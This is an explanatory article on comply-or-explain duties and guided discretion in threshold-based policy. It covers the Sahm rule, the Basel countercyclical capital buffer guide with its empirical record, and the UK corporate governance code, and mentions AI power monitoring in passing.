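# Comply-or-explain duties and guided discretion in threshold-based policy and AI power monitoring

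## What a presumption to act and a duty to explain are

A presumption to act is a rule that makes some response the default once a measured sign of danger appears, so anyone who wants to hold back has to give a reason. A duty to explain requires a person or body to publish the reasons for a decision, usually a decision to depart from what a rule or benchmark suggests. Lawmakers and regulators often combine the two, which limits discretion without removing it. Versions of this combination apply to bank capital, company boards, weapons budgets, bail and, more recently, large AI models. It could also be used in monitoring AI power concentration, which is the gathering of economic, political, military or informational power in few hands through AI.

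### One threshold, four rules

For example, in 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed an indicator, a measured quantity that people watch for signs of danger, based on US unemployment. It compares the three-month average of the unemployment rate with its low over the previous twelve months. The threshold, the value at which a rule attaches some consequence, is a rise of 0.5 percentage points. According to the magazine Reason, Sahm wanted stimulus payments to start automatically when the indicator crossed the threshold, without waiting for politicians to debate.

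In July 2024 the indicator reached 0.53. A few weeks later, the Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024) set out other evidence, most of which suggested that the economy was not in recession. Output had grown in the previous two quarters, employers were still adding jobs, and layoffs were lower than in the expansion before the pandemic. Sahm herself did not believe a recession had begun. The website atpercent notes that none followed, and EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no signals as of Dec. 3* (2026) reports that the indicator was back at 0.00 by 3 December 2026. What the government should have done in August 2024 depends on the rule attached to the threshold.

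Under an automatic trigger, crossing the threshold causes a fixed response that nobody may withhold, so the payments go out. The think tank AEI's *Democrats’ Automatic Stimulus Proposals Undermine the Administration’s “Strongest Economy” Claims* (2024) cites several bills that would have triggered benefits immediately when unemployment reached that level.

A rebuttable presumption is a default that holds in law until the affected party or the authority shows that it should not apply. For example, a law could require payments to go out unless the Treasury convinced a panel of economists within thirty days that demand was not collapsing.

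A duty to explain inaction would have left the decision with the Treasury. It could have withheld the money and published its reasons, citing the figures on jobs and output as a respectable explanation. It could have withheld the money even with a poor explanation, unless the rule gave someone the power to intervene.

Under open discretion, the authority may choose whether to respond and does not have to explain its choice. Congress had this discretion in 2024 and passed no stimulus, which was the right result and cost nothing. But one good outcome is weak evidence for open discretion, because the same discretion allows the months of debate at the start of a real recession that Sahm wanted to avoid.

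### The parts of a rule

Seven parts are enough to describe any of these arrangements. The right-hand column lists them for the invented Treasury rule with the thirty-day limit.

| Part | Meaning | Unemployment example |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | The measured quantity that people watch for signs of danger | Rise in average unemployment above its twelve-month low |
| Threshold | The value at which the rule attaches a consequence | 0.5 percentage points |
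| Default | The action that follows, or that others expect, unless someone gives a reason against it | Stimulus payments |
| Addressee | The person or body that must act or explain | The Treasury |
| Deadline | The date by which the addressee must have done one or the other | Thirty days after the crossing |
| Reviewer | Whoever judges the explanation | A panel of economists |
| Consequence of rejection | What happens if the reviewer finds the explanation inadequate | The payments go out |

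Debate tends to focus on the indicator and the threshold, but the lower rows matter at least as much, as a well-known proposal from banking shows. *The Macro-Prudential Authority* (Goodhart, 2011) proposed that the Financial Policy Committee, the Bank of England body responsible for the stability of the financial system as a whole, choose two to four "presumptive indicators", such as unusually fast growth in credit, house prices or leverage. When at least two signalled danger, the committee would either take countermeasures or explain in public to the Treasury Committee of the House of Commons why it had not.

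Goodhart rejected the Bank's own board as the reviewer, partly because its members were not appointed for their ability to assess policy. But the one-page version of the proposal that he gave to the Treasury Committee sets no deadline and attaches no consequence to a rejected explanation. The sanction is later embarrassment, because a governor who wrote that a housing boom was under control would have that letter on file if the boom collapsed. This may be a strong incentive for a governor who expects to be in office when that happens, but it is weaker for one about to retire.

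Goodhart also saw that an addressee could comply with a token action, such as raising the capital that banks must hold from 10% to 10.05%. He therefore wanted the committee to work out from historical data how large a response past episodes would have called for, so that outsiders would know what size of response to expect, as well as its direction. Similarly, an addressee that departs from the presumption can give a boilerplate explanation, one so general that it would fit any departure.

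### What happens if the addressee stays silent

Writers on the subject use "presumption", "guidance" and "comply or explain" loosely, applying the same names to three different designs. The designs differ in what happens if the deadline passes and the addressee has neither acted nor said anything.

If the rule is a rebuttable presumption, the default now takes effect. The addressee has lost the decision by saying nothing.

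Under guided discretion, by contrast, the authority decides freely but must consider a published benchmark and refer to it when explaining the decision. The model is *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010), from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international committee of bank supervisors. National authorities set an extra layer of bank capital, normally between zero and 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, and calculate a common guide to its size from the economy's ratio of credit to GDP. They should publish the guide regularly and consider it, but it "does not need to play a dominant role" in the decision. If an authority stayed silent, it would be ignoring the guidance, but the capital requirement would not change.

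A duty to explain can also stand alone, with no prescribed response. When British inflation strays too far from its target in either direction, the governor of the Bank of England has to write a letter explaining why. Neither the target nor the duty to write determines what the Bank should do next with interest rates.

A comply-or-explain duty requires a policymaker to follow a stated default or publish the reasons for departing from it. It shares features with the first two designs. Like a rebuttable presumption, it names an expected action, but the policymaker can depart from that action by publishing a reason, whether or not the reason persuades anyone. By this test, Goodhart's presumptive indicators amount to a comply-or-explain duty, despite their name, because a committee that neither acted nor explained itself would have breached its duty, but capital requirements would have stayed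 the same. He wanted "to shift the default choice from inaction to action", meaning that the committee would have to justify inaction, not that the law would impose the action.

The European Systemic Risk Board monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole. Its handbook for national authorities, ESRB (2014), uses "guided discretion" for a wider family of schemes that includes Goodhart's. The handbook distinguishes bounded discretion, where an authority uses its judgement within fixed limits, from conditional rules, which an authority may override. These labels describe how much freedom the authority has but not what follows if it says nothing, which is a good reason to keep to the narrower meaning of "guided discretion".

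One threshold can also carry different duties for different responses. Goodhart quotes a proposal by the law professors Luca Enriques and Gerard Hertig that would require supervisors to investigate any bank whose return on equity or cost of default insurance exceeds that of its peers by a set amount. After investigating, the supervisors could limit or forgo corrective action, as long as they disclosed why.

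### Broken promises and misfiring rules

Authorities that promise to act tend to wait when the time comes, because acting has visible costs now and waiting has uncertain costs later. This tendency is called inaction bias. It is an instance of a more general problem, described in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), in which the plan that looked best in advance no longer looks best when it has to be carried out. One of the paper's examples is a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built there, and nobody would if people believed that it would never pay for dams and levees. But once houses stand there, protecting them is the better choice, and builders who foresee this go ahead. An official who decides at that point takes the houses as given, and so ignores how the expected decision affected whether anyone built them. Financial authorities face the reverse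 temptation, to abstain after promising to act. Tighter capital or mortgage rules quickly impose costs on people who notice them, while the benefit is a crisis that does not happen. *Inaction in Macroprudential Supervision* (Schammo, 2019) adds pressure from industry lobbying and from politicians facing an election and, more subtly, the influence of the supervised firms' outlook on officials who have absorbed it.

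A fixed rule would hold authorities to their promise even when the indicator was wrong or nobody had foreseen the case. Unemployment gave a false signal in 2024, which Atpercent attributes to an influx of foreign-born workers into the labour force, though by the Congressional Research Service's breakdown people entering or re-entering the labour force made up only about a third of the rise. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision warned that its own guide can rise merely because GDP has fallen, in which case following it may be a mistake. Conversely, the European Central Bank (ECB, 2019) reported that the measure behind the guide tends to be too low after a long credit boom and well into the aftermath of a crisis. People also change their behaviour once an indicator carries consequences, which is known as Goodhart's Law. The ESRB also saw a danger that making statistical signals a requirement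 for action could worsen inaction bias, presumably because an authority that sees trouble coming by other means could then wait for the numbers.

### Measuring credibility and brittleness

Economists usually call a policy credible when people believe the announcement, and the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* presents this as the great attraction of rules. Belief is hard to observe and conduct is easier. So call a rule credible to the extent that action follows when action was warranted, and brittle to the extent that action follows when it was not:

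- credibility = warranted occasions on which the addressee acted ÷ all warranted occasions
- brittleness = unwarranted occasions on which the addressee acted ÷ all unwarranted occasions

The count of warranted occasions has to include dangers that the indicator missed. Otherwise a rule whose indicator misses dangers would score perfectly as long as everyone obeyed it. The count of unwarranted occasions should include only false alarms, meaning threshold crossings that called for no response, because also counting every quiet month would make almost any rule look good.

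Suppose Sahm's payments had been automatic since 1960. The Congressional Research Service counts nine recessions from then to 2024, and the indicator crossed its threshold by the fourth month of every one, so credibility is nine out of nine. This somewhat overstates the rule's reliability, since Sahm devised it in 2019, when eight of the nine recessions were already on record. The indicator also crossed in November 1976 and July 2024 with no recession. Payments would have followed both times, so brittleness is two out of two, the maximum, as it always is for an automatic trigger. Two further crossings, in December 1959 and October 1969, came before recessions, and whether early stimulus counts as a mistake is a matter of judgement. The hope is that a duty to explain would have led the Treasury to withhold payments in 1976 and 2024 and still pay in the nine recessions, but it might have withheld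 them in several of those recessions too.

The weak point in both fractions is the word "warranted", because someone has to decide what was warranted, usually with hindsight. Schammo points out that waiting can be sensible when better information is on its way, the action is hard to reverse and the authority can choose its moment. But he also notes that an authority that waits learns nothing about how an untried tool works, and that by the time the situation is clear it may be too late to use the tool. Inaction after a threshold is crossed therefore does not prove inaction bias. The reasons the authority gave at the time, checked against what happened next, are better evidence, and a duty to explain at least puts them on record.

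### Seven cases

Seven existing arrangements differ enough in their parts to show what each part contributes. The Basel guide for bank capital buffers shows the separate role of a benchmark that an authority must address but may then set aside. Corporate governance codes show how explanation works when the reviewers have money at stake, because a company that departs from a code answers mainly to its shareholders. Central bank letters and the ESRB's "act or explain" recommendations show what publicity can do when the addressee is a public authority and the reviewer cannot take the decision away from it.

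Cost overruns in US weapons programmes trigger a drastic default, which is cancellation unless the Secretary of Defense certifies that the programme should continue. In Kentucky, many judges face a presumption of release across a great many bail cases, so researchers can measure whether the judges' conduct changed and for how long. Size thresholds in EU digital and AI law shift the burden of rebuttal from the authority to any company that wants to escape the rule. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models, wrote the safety policy that applies to it and can rewrite that policy, a problem that the other six cases mostly avoid.

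## The Basel guide for bank capital buffers

A bank's capital is the funding that comes from its owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Regulators require every bank to hold a minimum amount. After the financial crisis of 2007–2008, they added the countercyclical capital buffer, an extra layer that national authorities are supposed to raise during credit booms and remove when a boom turns to bust. The Basel guide to setting the buffer's size is a nearly pure example of guided discretion, and economists have compared about a decade of authorities' decisions with it.

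### How the buffer works

In a crisis, losses reduce a bank's capital and push it towards the regulatory minimum. The easiest way to stay above the minimum is to lend less, which deepens the downturn and causes more losses. A buffer that the authority can switch off lets banks absorb losses and keep lending. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision made this the buffer's main aim and treated any slowing of the credit boom as a side benefit.

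Banks get up to twelve months' notice of an increase, to give them time to build up the capital, while a reduction takes effect at once. An authority therefore has to decide at least a year before trouble arrives, when lending is profitable, nothing has gone wrong, and inaction bias is likely to be strongest.

The buffer rules are much stricter for banks than for the authorities that set the buffer, which hold all the discretion. A bank that falls below the required level faces automatic limits on dividends, share buybacks and pay, as Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer (2020) explain in *The countercyclical capital buffer*, a survey of 33 countries for Norway's central bank. Foreign banks must also meet the requirement on their loans to the country's borrowers, up to a rate of 2.5%.

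### Calculating the guide

The Basel Committee compared many indicators, including GDP growth, property and share prices, bank profits, loan losses and the interest premium on corporate bonds. The gap between the ratio of credit to GDP and its long-run trend performed best. Property and share prices rose above trend before crises but fell back too early. Low loan losses would have led to very high buffers near the start of every expansion.

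The ratio comes first:

ratio = credit ÷ GDP × 100

Credit here means all borrowing by households and non-financial companies, whether from banks, foreign lenders or bondholders. The measure excludes government debt because that debt tends to fall in good times, so including it would make the signal less clear.

A rising ratio does not prove that anything is wrong, since credit grows faster than output in most economies as their financial systems develop. The guide therefore compares the ratio with a trend from the Hodrick-Prescott filter, a standard tool for splitting a series into a smooth path and the fluctuations around it. If *y* is the ratio and *g* the trend, the filter picks the values of *g* that minimise

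Σ (yₜ − gₜ)² + λ Σ [(gₜ − gₜ₋₁) − (gₜ₋₁ − gₜ₋₂)]²

The first sum penalises gaps between the trend and the data, and the second penalises changes in the trend's slope. The smoothing parameter λ sets the balance between them. At λ = 0 the trend equals the data, and as λ grows the trend approaches a straight line. Economists usually set λ to 1,600 for business cycles in quarterly data. The Basel Committee chose 400,000 because credit cycles last longer. By the usual rule, λ rises with the fourth power of the cycle's length, so 400,000 suits cycles about four times as long as a business cycle (1,600 × 4⁴ = 409,600).

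The filter is also "one-sided", meaning the trend for each quarter uses only data up to that quarter, because an authority deciding in 2006 could not have known the figures for 2008.

Subtracting the trend from the ratio gives the gap, in percentage points of GDP, and the gap determines the guide:

- below 2 points, the guide is zero
- from 2 to 10 points, the guide is −0.625 + 0.3125 × gap
- above 10 points, the guide is 2.5%

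The slope of 0.3125 spreads the maximum of 2.5% evenly over the eight points between the thresholds. If a country's ratio is 156 and its trend is 150, the gap is 6 and the guide is −0.625 + 0.3125 × 6 = 1.25% of risk-weighted assets, which weight each loan by its risk. A bank with 100 billion euros of risk-weighted assets would need an extra 1.25 billion euros of capital.

The Basel Committee worked through British data as an example. The first four columns come from its figures, and the last applies the formula.

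| Quarter | Ratio | Trend | Gap | Guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 Q1 | 121.4 | 121.1 | 0.3 | 0% |
| 2004 Q3 | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| 2006 Q1 | 134.3 | 128.1 | 6.2 | 1.31% |
| 2007 Q1 | 143.6 | 133.3 | 10.3 | 2.5% |
| 2009 Q1 | 171.3 | 147.5 | 23.8 | 2.5% |

The gap crossed the lower threshold three years before the British banking crisis began in the third quarter of 2007, early enough to build a buffer. But with GDP falling, the guide was still at its maximum in early 2009, when banks needed relief. An authority that followed the formula mechanically would have kept the requirement in place through the worst of the crisis, so the Basel Committee left the timing of the release to judgement.

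The committee chose the thresholds of 2 and 10 by studying past crises. The lower threshold had to be low enough for the gap to cross it two or three years before a crisis, but high enough that the gap would not cross it in normal times. The upper one had to be low enough for the buffer to reach its maximum before major crises, including the 2007 US crisis. In the committee's table, the gap averaged more than 2 points in the second year before 20 of 24 banking crises. The exceptions were South Africa in 1989, Germany and Switzerland in 2007, and Japan in 2008. The committee classed the last three as crises that reached banks through their exposures abroad, which domestic credit could hardly have revealed. Even authorities that followed the guide perfectly would therefore have acted in time on only 20 of 24 warranted occasions, a credibility of 83%. That figure is optimistic because the committee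 fitted the thresholds to the same crises.

### What authorities have to explain

The Basel Committee set out five principles for using the guide. Decisions should aim to protect banks from the losses that follow excessive credit growth. Authorities should treat the guide as a common reference point, watch for misleading signals, release the buffer promptly under stress, and remember that they have other tools, such as limits on mortgage size relative to house price.

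The presumption in favour of the guide is weak, and the document describes it in two ways. A technical annex lets authorities choose another rate "subject to providing a public and transparent explanation", which is close to a comply-or-explain duty. But under the principle in the main text, the guide need not be dominant, and authorities are only expected to explain what information they used and how. An authority could do that by discussing house prices and loan quality in detail while barely explaining why its buffer differs from the guide.

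The timetable also favours inaction. The committee suggested that authorities review the buffer every quarter but comment in public at least once a year, and more often when they change it or their outlook shifts. An authority that raises the buffer is therefore expected to explain itself promptly, while one that leaves it at zero can wait for its annual statement. Goodhart had wanted the burden of explanation to fall on authorities that did not act.

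EU law is stricter because, under Directive 2013/36/EU, the national authority must publish the credit ratio, the gap, the guide, the buffer rate and a justification for that rate every quarter, even when the rate stays at zero. In Recommendation ESRB/2014/1, the ESRB told authorities to look beyond the gap at signs such as overvalued property, external deficits and weak bank balance sheets when building up the buffer, and at measures of market stress when deciding whether to release it. Like the Basel Committee, the ESRB ruled out any mechanical link between the guide and the decision.

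This design has an indicator, a threshold, an addressee and, in the EU, a deadline. It is weaker on who reviews an explanation and what happens if it is rejected. Within the euro area's banking union, the ECB assesses national rates and can press for higher ones, and the ESRB has its own procedure for judging inaction. Elsewhere, an authority may have no reviewer with real power. Of the 58 countries examined in *New Financial Stability Governance Structures and Central Banks* (Edge and Liang, 2017), 41 had a multi-agency financial stability committee. Only two of these committees could direct another agency to act against a boom, and only 11 could issue "comply or explain" directives.

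### How decisions compared with the guide

In the most recent test, *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, Döme and Sigmund (2025) studied buffer decisions in the EU, Norway and Iceland from 2015 to 2023. They regressed each authority's announced rate on the guide from two quarters earlier, since credit and GDP data arrive late. Their main version compares each country only with itself over time, so a country's general preference for high or low capital does not affect the result.

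Across 709 observations from 29 countries, the coefficient of the buffer on the guide was −0.03, with a standard error of 0.08 and a 95% confidence interval of about −0.19 to 0.13. If authorities had followed the guide, the coefficient would have been close to 1, because an extra point on the guide would have gone with an extra point on the buffer. With a lag of four quarters, the coefficient was −0.004. Excluding the pandemic, when authorities cut their buffers quickly, made little difference.

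This is weak evidence that authorities disregarded the guide wholesale, because the guide was at zero in at least three-quarters of the observations. At the median, the credit-to-GDP ratio was almost 17 points below trend. The regression therefore depends on the minority of countries where the guide moved. Authorities also did not, on the whole, require less capital than the formula implied. The average buffer in the sample was 0.30%, almost double the average guide of 0.16%.

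Other studies also find that the gap had little influence, but they differ on what influenced decisions instead. Herz and Keller (2023), in *How Do Regulators Set the Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, call the result a puzzle and find that decisions followed house prices and the share of bad loans. Edge and Liang (2022), in *Financial Stability Committees and the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, find that fast credit growth made an increase in the buffer considerably more likely, while the gap had no significant effect.

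Döme and Sigmund conclude that the ESRB's additional indicators did not drive decisions either, but their own estimates only partly support this. In the three models that compare countries and include the full set of indicators, ten extra percentage points of household loan growth over two years was associated with a buffer 0.25 to 0.4 percentage points higher, a statistically significant effect in all three. Authorities therefore probably did respond to credit, though not to the Basel guide's measure of it.

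The disagreement over house prices may come from the choice of countries. Herz and Keller studied only countries that had activated the buffer at some point, whereas Döme and Sigmund included those that never had. House prices could influence when a willing authority activates the buffer without explaining which authorities are willing to use it.

### Holding back when the guide was positive

A single coefficient combines two different departures from the guide. An authority can keep its buffer at zero, or well below the guide, when the guide is positive, or it can set a buffer when the guide is at zero. Only the first is the inaction that a presumption to act should prevent.

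Finland is the clearest example of a country setting its buffer below the guide. In Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer's survey of rates and gaps from 2014 to early 2020, Finland's guide was above zero at times, but the country never activated the buffer. Germany announced a rate of 0.25% only in 2019 and withdrew it in March 2020, before it took effect. The Czech Republic, France, Hong Kong and Sweden also set rates below the guide at some point. Hong Kong and Sweden raised their rates more slowly or by less than the guide indicated, but both eventually reached 2.5%.

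Döme and Sigmund repeated their test without the countries that had adopted a permanent positive buffer, which left those where the guide was most likely to matter. The coefficient on the guide was 0.01, with a standard error of 0.03, so a guide of 1% was associated with a buffer at most about 0.06 percentage points higher than a guide of zero. This is the best evidence that the presumption had almost no effect, though it still depends on the few countries where the guide rose above zero.

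All six authorities that set rates below the guide gave reasons, and according to the Norges Bank survey they all stressed other indicators and their own judgement. The Basel principles allow these grounds, but such grounds would fit almost any departure unless the authority also says which indicators it means and what reading would change its mind. The survey found that countries that used the buffer actively tended to say more about their methods and reasons.

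Holding back may have been right in some of these cases. None of the six had a banking crisis between 2014 and the pandemic, and the pandemic did not start with a credit boom. The formula that implied more capital in Finland may have given a false alarm. However, the absence of a crisis does not show whether the authorities judged the risk well or were lucky.

### Acting when the guide was at zero

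Setting a buffer when the guide indicated none was at least as common. Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer list Belgium, Bulgaria, Denmark, Iceland, Ireland, Lithuania and the United Kingdom as countries that announced positive rates despite credit-to-GDP gaps far below zero. According to the ECB, Lithuania already had a 0.5% rate in force by February 2019, when almost every other euro area country was still at zero. By the end of 2019, 15 of the 33 countries in the Norges Bank survey had announced a positive rate, eight of them at 2% or more.

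These authorities departed from the guide in the direction its designers would have preferred if they had to choose one. The regression implicitly treats them as disobedient, which misses the purpose of a presumption to act. Their decisions also proved useful in 2020, when almost every country with a buffer lowered it to help banks keep lending. This was the first time that many countries had used the tool in a downturn. However, most of those that cut to zero had little to release because their rates were already low.

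The survey found only a few cases where the buffer matched the guide, mostly when a country such as France or Sweden was first switching the buffer on. Even these cases are not much of a success for the guide, because the authorities did not give it much weight in their reasons.

Many authorities also changed the benchmark. About half the countries in the survey calculated an alternative gap from a narrower measure of credit, usually bank loans alone. Hungary raised the lower threshold from 2 to 4 points, partly to leave room for its financial system to grow. Ireland replaced GDP with a modified measure of national income because the accounts of multinational companies distort its GDP. Hong Kong calculates one guide from credit and property prices and another from signs of stress in its banks, then uses the lower one.

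The Irish change is hard to fault, and the ESRB and the Basel Committee encouraged countries to adapt the measure. But an authority that helps to define the benchmark has less to explain when it departs from the standard version. The requirement to publish that version alongside any national one is a useful safeguard.

### Who decides and who pays

Edge and Liang found that countries with stronger financial stability committees, meaning those with tools and a voting process, were more likely to raise the buffer, and more likely still where the committee or the finance ministry could set the rate itself. They suggest that a body with a new responsibility has to build a new routine for assessing risk, and that doing so gives it influence over the outcome. Most countries had not set up a strong committee. Explanation alone may therefore have limited effect, since the gap, a published benchmark,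 seems to have influenced decisions less than a body with the power and habit of making them.

Döme and Sigmund looked at who pays for banking supervision. Buffers were about 0.4 points higher where banks contributed nothing to its funding, and about 0.56 points higher after controlling for other economic conditions. Döme and Sigmund suggest that this may reflect regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the firms it oversees, or simply that agencies dependent on banks have too little money to do the job.

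The result is suggestive at best. Only seven countries in the sample had supervision without any bank funding, and four of them (Greece, Italy, Portugal and Romania) had not activated the buffer by 2020. The higher average therefore comes largely from the other three, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic and Sweden. The effect also shrinks to 0.06 points, well within the margin of error, without the countries that had adopted a permanent positive buffer. Funding may therefore matter mainly by affecting whether countries adopt such a buffer. Adoption was about 20% more likely where banks did not fund supervision.

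Authorities that took money from banks appeared to stay closer to the guide than those that did not. But the guide was usually at zero, so staying close to it was also the cheapest policy for banks. When the guide is low, it can support the reluctance to raise buffers that it was designed to overcome.

### What the guide might have done in 2006

Döme and Sigmund calculated how much extra capital European banks would have held at the end of 2006 if the guide had been a binding rule. For each EU country with a positive guide, they multiplied the guide by an estimate of banks' risk-weighted assets. The total is about 289 billion euros in their summary and 287 billion in their introduction and table. EU governments spent around 240 billion euros supporting financial institutions between 2007 and 2017, so Döme and Sigmund conclude the extra capital would have been enough to cover this spending.

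The country figures behind this total almost certainly contain a currency error. Hungary accounts for 182 of the 287 billion because its bank lending is listed as 11.3 trillion euros, close to the annual output of the entire EU at the time. That lending figure makes sense in Hungarian forints, and the entries for Denmark, Sweden and the Czech Republic also look like amounts in national currency. The seven euro countries in the table add up to only 55 billion euros. Converting the other four at late-2006 exchange rates adds roughly 6 billion, for a total of about 61 billion euros, or a quarter of what governments spent. The true total would be somewhat higher, because the table omits the United Kingdom, where the guide stood at 1.84%.

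Even if the total were correct, extra capital in Spanish banks could not have absorbed losses in German ones, and the German guide was at zero. The calculation also assumes that banks had no spare capital and would have raised every euro of the new requirement, so it gives an upper bound, as the authors acknowledge. But it leaves out the possibility that higher requirements might have reduced the losses by slowing the boom.

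More importantly for the design of such rules, the exercise assumes that authorities always follow the guide, so it estimates what an automatic trigger would have achieved. Under guided discretion, authorities in 2006 could have published the guide, cited strong bank profits and low defaults, and left the buffer at zero. The rest of the paper suggests that many would have done so.

Even with these corrections, the exercise shows a warning sign, because the guide was at its maximum in Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain throughout 2005 and 2006. A duty to explain would at least have required the Irish and Spanish authorities to write down every quarter why they thought the credit boom was safe.

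### Was the gap a poor indicator?

Authorities have a serious argument that they were right to ignore the gap. The formula worked well before 2007 but was nearly useless for the next decade because of the trend it uses.

In the British data, the trend was rising by 0.3 points of GDP a quarter in early 1999. By the second quarter of 2009 it was rising by 2.2 points a quarter, because the filter had treated the boom as part of the trend. Credit would have had to grow by almost nine points of GDP a year to stop the gap from shrinking. When lending slowed, the gap fell far below zero and stayed there. Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer call this the filter's end-point problem, because it comes from the extra weight the filter gives to the most recent observations.

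Schüler (2019), in *On the reference indicator for determining the Basel III countercyclical capital buffer*, makes the related criticism that the Basel settings emphasise cycles of up to about 30 years and hide shorter ones, although the length of credit cycles varies a good deal between countries. The gap could therefore give no warning of a second crisis ten or fifteen years after the first. In early 2018 the US gap was still deeply negative although lending had recovered. Schüler and two colleagues developed an alternative measure based on joint rises in credit and asset prices. It quickly registered both the 2007 crisis and the recovery, and it predicted crises better across the G7 and a group of 13 European countries.

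Schüler shares the ESRB's worry that a statistical signal can worsen inaction bias. The gap is the official starting point and often the first item on the agenda, so if it stays low while other evidence shows excessive lending, a hesitant authority can give it too much weight.

Wezel (2019), in *Conceptual Issues in Calibrating the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, found in a sample of EU countries that the gap was not always the best indicator of how much capital banks need to cover unexpectedly large loan losses. The buffer guide also depends on which data an authority uses. For Britain in the first quarter of 2004, the Basel Committee's figures imply a guide of zero, while the later data in Döme and Sigmund imply 1.28%. For the Netherlands, the committee's figures imply a guide of about 1.9% or more throughout 2006, while the later data imply zero. Wider definitions of credit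 and ordinary data revisions probably explain most of these differences, but an authority in either country could have used the same formula to defend opposite decisions.

The gap also has defenders. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements later tested the econometrician James Hamilton's proposed replacement for the Hodrick-Prescott filter and found that it did no better. The gap gave early warning of most crises in the historical record, which few other measures can match.

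A poor indicator explains a good part of what authorities did, including why Ireland and Lithuania acted while the gap was negative, and it may excuse some of those that held back. But it does not explain why whether a country used the buffer depended on the strength of its committee. If authorities had only been replacing a bad measure with better ones, countries in similar conditions should have ended up with similar buffers, whoever was in charge. They did not, so institutional reluctance probably mattered too, though the studies cannot show how much.

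### A positive buffer in normal times

Authorities increasingly require a buffer without waiting for a signal. Under a positive cycle-neutral buffer, they keep the rate above zero when risks are neither high nor low, and still raise or release the buffer as circumstances change.

The United Kingdom was the first to adopt a normal buffer rate, which it set at about 1% and raised to about 2% in December 2019. The Czech Republic and Lithuania also adopted a normal rate. Denmark, Ireland and Norway chose a milder version in which they activate the buffer early in the credit cycle, but only after explicitly judging that risks may be starting to build. Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer point out that a normal rate needs no such judgement. This difference matters for inaction bias because an authority can postpone any decision it has to take.

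The pandemic made the case for building the buffer in normal times much stronger. Credit-to-GDP gaps had been negative in many countries from 2015 to 2019, and other indicators showed no excess either, so authorities had little to release when a shock came from outside the financial system. Banks are also reluctant to use capital that regulators still formally require, because they fear how supervisors and markets will react. They are more willing to keep lending when the authority openly lowers the requirement, which it can only do if the requirement is above zero. Lang and Menno (2023) argue on theoretical grounds, in *The state-dependent impact of changes in bank capital requirements*, that the effect of changing the requirement depends on conditions at the time, which also favours building the buffer in normal times.

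Döme and Sigmund counted nine countries in their sample as following this approach by the end of 2023, including Estonia from late 2022 and the Netherlands from 2023. Behn, Pereira and colleagues discussed its use across the banking union in *A positive neutral rate for the countercyclical capital buffer* (2023), and the Joint Vienna Institute's *Towards Positive Neutral Countercyclical Capital Buffer Rates in the JVI Region* (2023) lists Armenia and Georgia among the adopters outside the EU. The approach has since spread to Spain, where the first half a percentage point took effect in October 2025, and Portugal, where a rate of 0.75% took effect in January 2026.

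In Döme and Sigmund's data, countries with this approach had buffers about one percentage point higher than the rest. The guide alone accounted for about 1% of the variation in buffers, and adding the approach to the model raised that to 44%. The link is partly true by definition, since a country that promises a positive buffer will usually have one. Döme and Sigmund also treat Sweden and Iceland as following the approach from the start of 2015, although the 2020 Norges Bank survey lists neither among the countries with a policy of building the buffer early. The category may therefore, to some extent, just pick out countries with high buffers.

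The drawback of this approach is that banks must hold the extra capital even in years without a boom, and Döme and Sigmund want more research on whether the benefits justify it. Part of its appeal is that the authority no longer has to recognise a boom in time. If it does nothing, its banks keep a buffer of 1% or 2% that it can release in the next crisis, whereas under a normal rate of zero they would have had no buffer. These countries still publish the guide, but their main protection against inaction is the higher default rate.

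## Corporate governance codes

A corporate governance code sets out how a company should organise its board, for example by giving the jobs of chairman and chief executive to different people. A company listed in the UK may depart from any provision of the national code if it publishes its reasons. Austria, Germany and several other countries have adopted the same approach. The UK code's defaults have had much more influence than the Basel guide to bank capital buffers. Most large British companies came to follow most of the provisions, including some that few companies had followed before. Companies that departed from a provision often explained why poorly or not at all, and the shareholders who were supposed to judge the explanations seem to have given them little attention.

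### The Cadbury Code of 1992

In May 1991 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up a committee to deal with low confidence in company accounts. Scandals at the bank BCCI and in Robert Maxwell's business empire, and a row over directors' pay, soon brought the committee more attention than its chairman, Adrian Cadbury, had expected. The Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance (1992) published a Code of Best Practice for the boards of all listed companies registered in the UK. The committee said the code stayed close to what good companies already did.

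The code had no legal force of its own. The Stock Exchange gave it some by requiring every company, as a new condition of listing, to state in its annual report whether it complied and to give reasons for any area in which it did not. The Exchange could publicly censure a company that broke this rule, but shareholders would decide whether the reasons were good enough.

The Cadbury committee expected a voluntary code to work better than a statute. It thought a law would set a minimum standard, and boards would be more likely to follow its letter than its spirit. Under a voluntary code, shareholders could push companies towards best practice while leaving some room for unusual circumstances. From the start, the committee backed the code with a warning that legislation would probably follow if companies did not support it.

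The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK markets, sets out the current listing rule in *UKLR 6.6 Annual financial report* (2024). A company must name each provision that it did not follow, say for how long, and give its reasons. Its auditors have to review the statement for only seven of the provisions. A parallel FCA rule, *DTR 7.2 Corporate governance statements*, traces the duty to explain departures to article 20 of the EU's Accounting Directive. Both rules require a statement but let the company choose how it governs itself. A company that neither complies nor explains has broken the listing rules, but the breach does not change its board, so this is a comply-or-explain duty and not a rebuttable presumption.

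The code also has no indicator. Its provisions apply by default to every listed company every year, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The listing rules come nearest to a threshold, with separate diversity targets. A company must give reasons if, for instance, women hold less than 40% of its board seats.

A standing default, like a positive buffer in normal times, applies whether or not there is a warning sign. But a company can reuse last year's explanation, and shareholders get no signal about when to read it closely. Governance codes are therefore better evidence about how people write and read explanations than about whether they respond to warnings.

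Companies soon made the statement routinely, but they were less reliable in giving reasons for non-compliance. Cadbury reported in a paper for a December 1994 committee meeting that all but one of 631 companies had included the statement. According to The Independent, the consultancy PIRC found that 53% of Britain's top companies did not fully comply with the code. Three of them, including the pest control company Rentokil, gave no material reason, and six others gave very little.

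### More compliance, few good reasons

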